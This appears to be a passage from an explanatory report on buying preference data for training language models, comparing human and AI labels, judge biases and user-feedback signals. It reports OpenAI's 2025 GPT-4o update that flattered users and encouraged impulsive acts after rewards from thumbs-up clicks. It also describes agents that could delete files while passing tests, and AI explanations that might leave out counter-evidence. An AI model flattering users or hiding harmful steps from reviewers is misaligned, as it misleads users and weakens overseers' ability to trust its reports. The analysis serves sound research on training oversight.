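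The researchers then compared human and synthetic data on a fixed budget. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. $1,000 would buy 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tested both, and most of the improvement came from a few hundred dollars of data.

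Human data never caught up with synthetic data on summaries. On helpfulness it caught up only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries before training, 20 per cent after training on $300 of human data, and 53 per cent after training on $15,600 of it. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

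The experiment is biased towards AI labels in two ways. Another language model judged the responses, so any preference that AI judges share and people don't would favour synthetic data. The synthetic pairs also contained new responses from a model that already followed instructions well, and the trained models learned to imitate them. Part of the advantage may come from these better examples rather than from the labels. All the runs used stored data, so they don't show whether people or AI judges are the better source of fresh comparisons.

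Banerjee and colleagues compared the choices of the judge that scored the results with those of two of the paper's authors. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the two authors 72 and 76 per cent of the time, a little less often than they agreed with each other. On summaries, it agreed with each author more often than the two agreed with each other. The two authors labelled only 50 comparisons per task, so each figure could be off by about 12 points.

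A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human preference data as noisy but with little bias, and synthetic data as the reverse. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. Language model judges tend to favour longer answers, and asking the same judge 32 times doesn't correct this. They may also favour whichever answer comes first, which Banerjee and colleagues addressed by shuffling the order. People have biases too, including a liking for flattery, so human data has little bias only in comparison with synthetic data.

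### Dividing the work between people and AI

A developer can use AI labels for most pairs and human labels for the rest. If AI labels cost one cent each and human labels $1.30, labelling 100,000 pairs with people handling a tenth of them costs about $14,000, compared with $130,000 for human labels alone.

The weak point is the choice of pairs to send to people. If people see only the pairs on which AI judges disagree or are unsure, the judges' confident errors stay in the data. Suppose the judges are confident about 90,000 of 100,000 pairs and wrong about a tenth of those. Checking the other 10,000 pairs, however carefully, will not reveal those 9,000 errors. A random check of 1,000 confident pairs would cost $1,300 and estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

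Pairs that are hard for AI may also be hard for people. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team first gave its annotators pairs with a fairly objective answer, and discarded those where the annotator couldn't tell which response was better. Language models checked facts, mathematics and code in advance. This selection gives clean data, but the reward model learns little about questions that reasonable people disagree about.

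The team compared several ways of labelling with its verified human labels.

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The last method gave the AI judge up to eight human-labelled pairs, chosen for their relevance to the new pair. A human label can therefore guide many cheap AI labels as well as train the reward model. The comparison is slightly unfair to unaided people, however, because the annotators who made the reference labels could use AI tools.

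*Skywork-Reward-V2* also works through a $50,000 budget, with prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for automatic filtering. Its suggested split exceeds the budget, because 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided ones use all the money before any filtering. Cutting the guided labels to 300,000 would free $10,000, enough to filter a million pairs. The team's own results suggest that how pairs are selected matters more than how many there are. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement. A small reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

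### Reactions from users

Developers can also collect feedback from users of their products at almost no cost per label. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two responses, or continue the conversation. This feedback is up to date because the responses come from the model in use. But a thumbs-up on a single response isn't a comparison, and only some users click.

Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five, including "love" reactions and written complaints, but kept only two, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation. They used these two only to help choose training examples.

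On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that gave user reactions a more direct role in training. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

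OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the sycophantic model from going out. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had reacted well. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on a reward that already trains it to be liked, because both rely on similar evidence.

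OpenAI named several changes, including the use of clicks, that may have contributed to the sycophancy, but it called this explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure and takes longer to observe, which removes some of the advantage of using a live product. Online collection can make sure that raters judge current behaviour, but it can't make their immediate reactions a good measure of what they want.

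### Why long tasks cost more

Most of these prices are for comparing answers that a person can read in a minute or so. An AI agent may spend hours on one task, searching files, running programs and changing its plans. If the record of a task is 20,000 words long, reading two such records at 240 words a minute takes 2.8 hours, and at $60 an hour one comparison costs $167. At that price, even 20,000 comparisons would cost $3.3 million.

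The rater still only chooses between two records, so the extra reading gives the learning algorithm no more information. The algorithm must also identify which of many steps made the difference. High prices strengthen the case for asking fewer questions, but each online round has to wait for the agent as well as the rater. If a run takes four hours and a comparison takes 2.8 hours, 313 rounds take about three months, even with agents and raters working day and night.

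Developers can shorten the task by showing people only the result. A rater may then approve a program because it passes its tests, but won't see whether the agent deleted someone's files along the way. Short segments are also quicker to judge, though a sensible early step may look pointless to someone who can't see what followed. Asghari and colleagues suggest that a person could instead check an AI's explanation of why one response is better. This would save reading time, but the person would depend on the AI to include any evidence against its conclusion.
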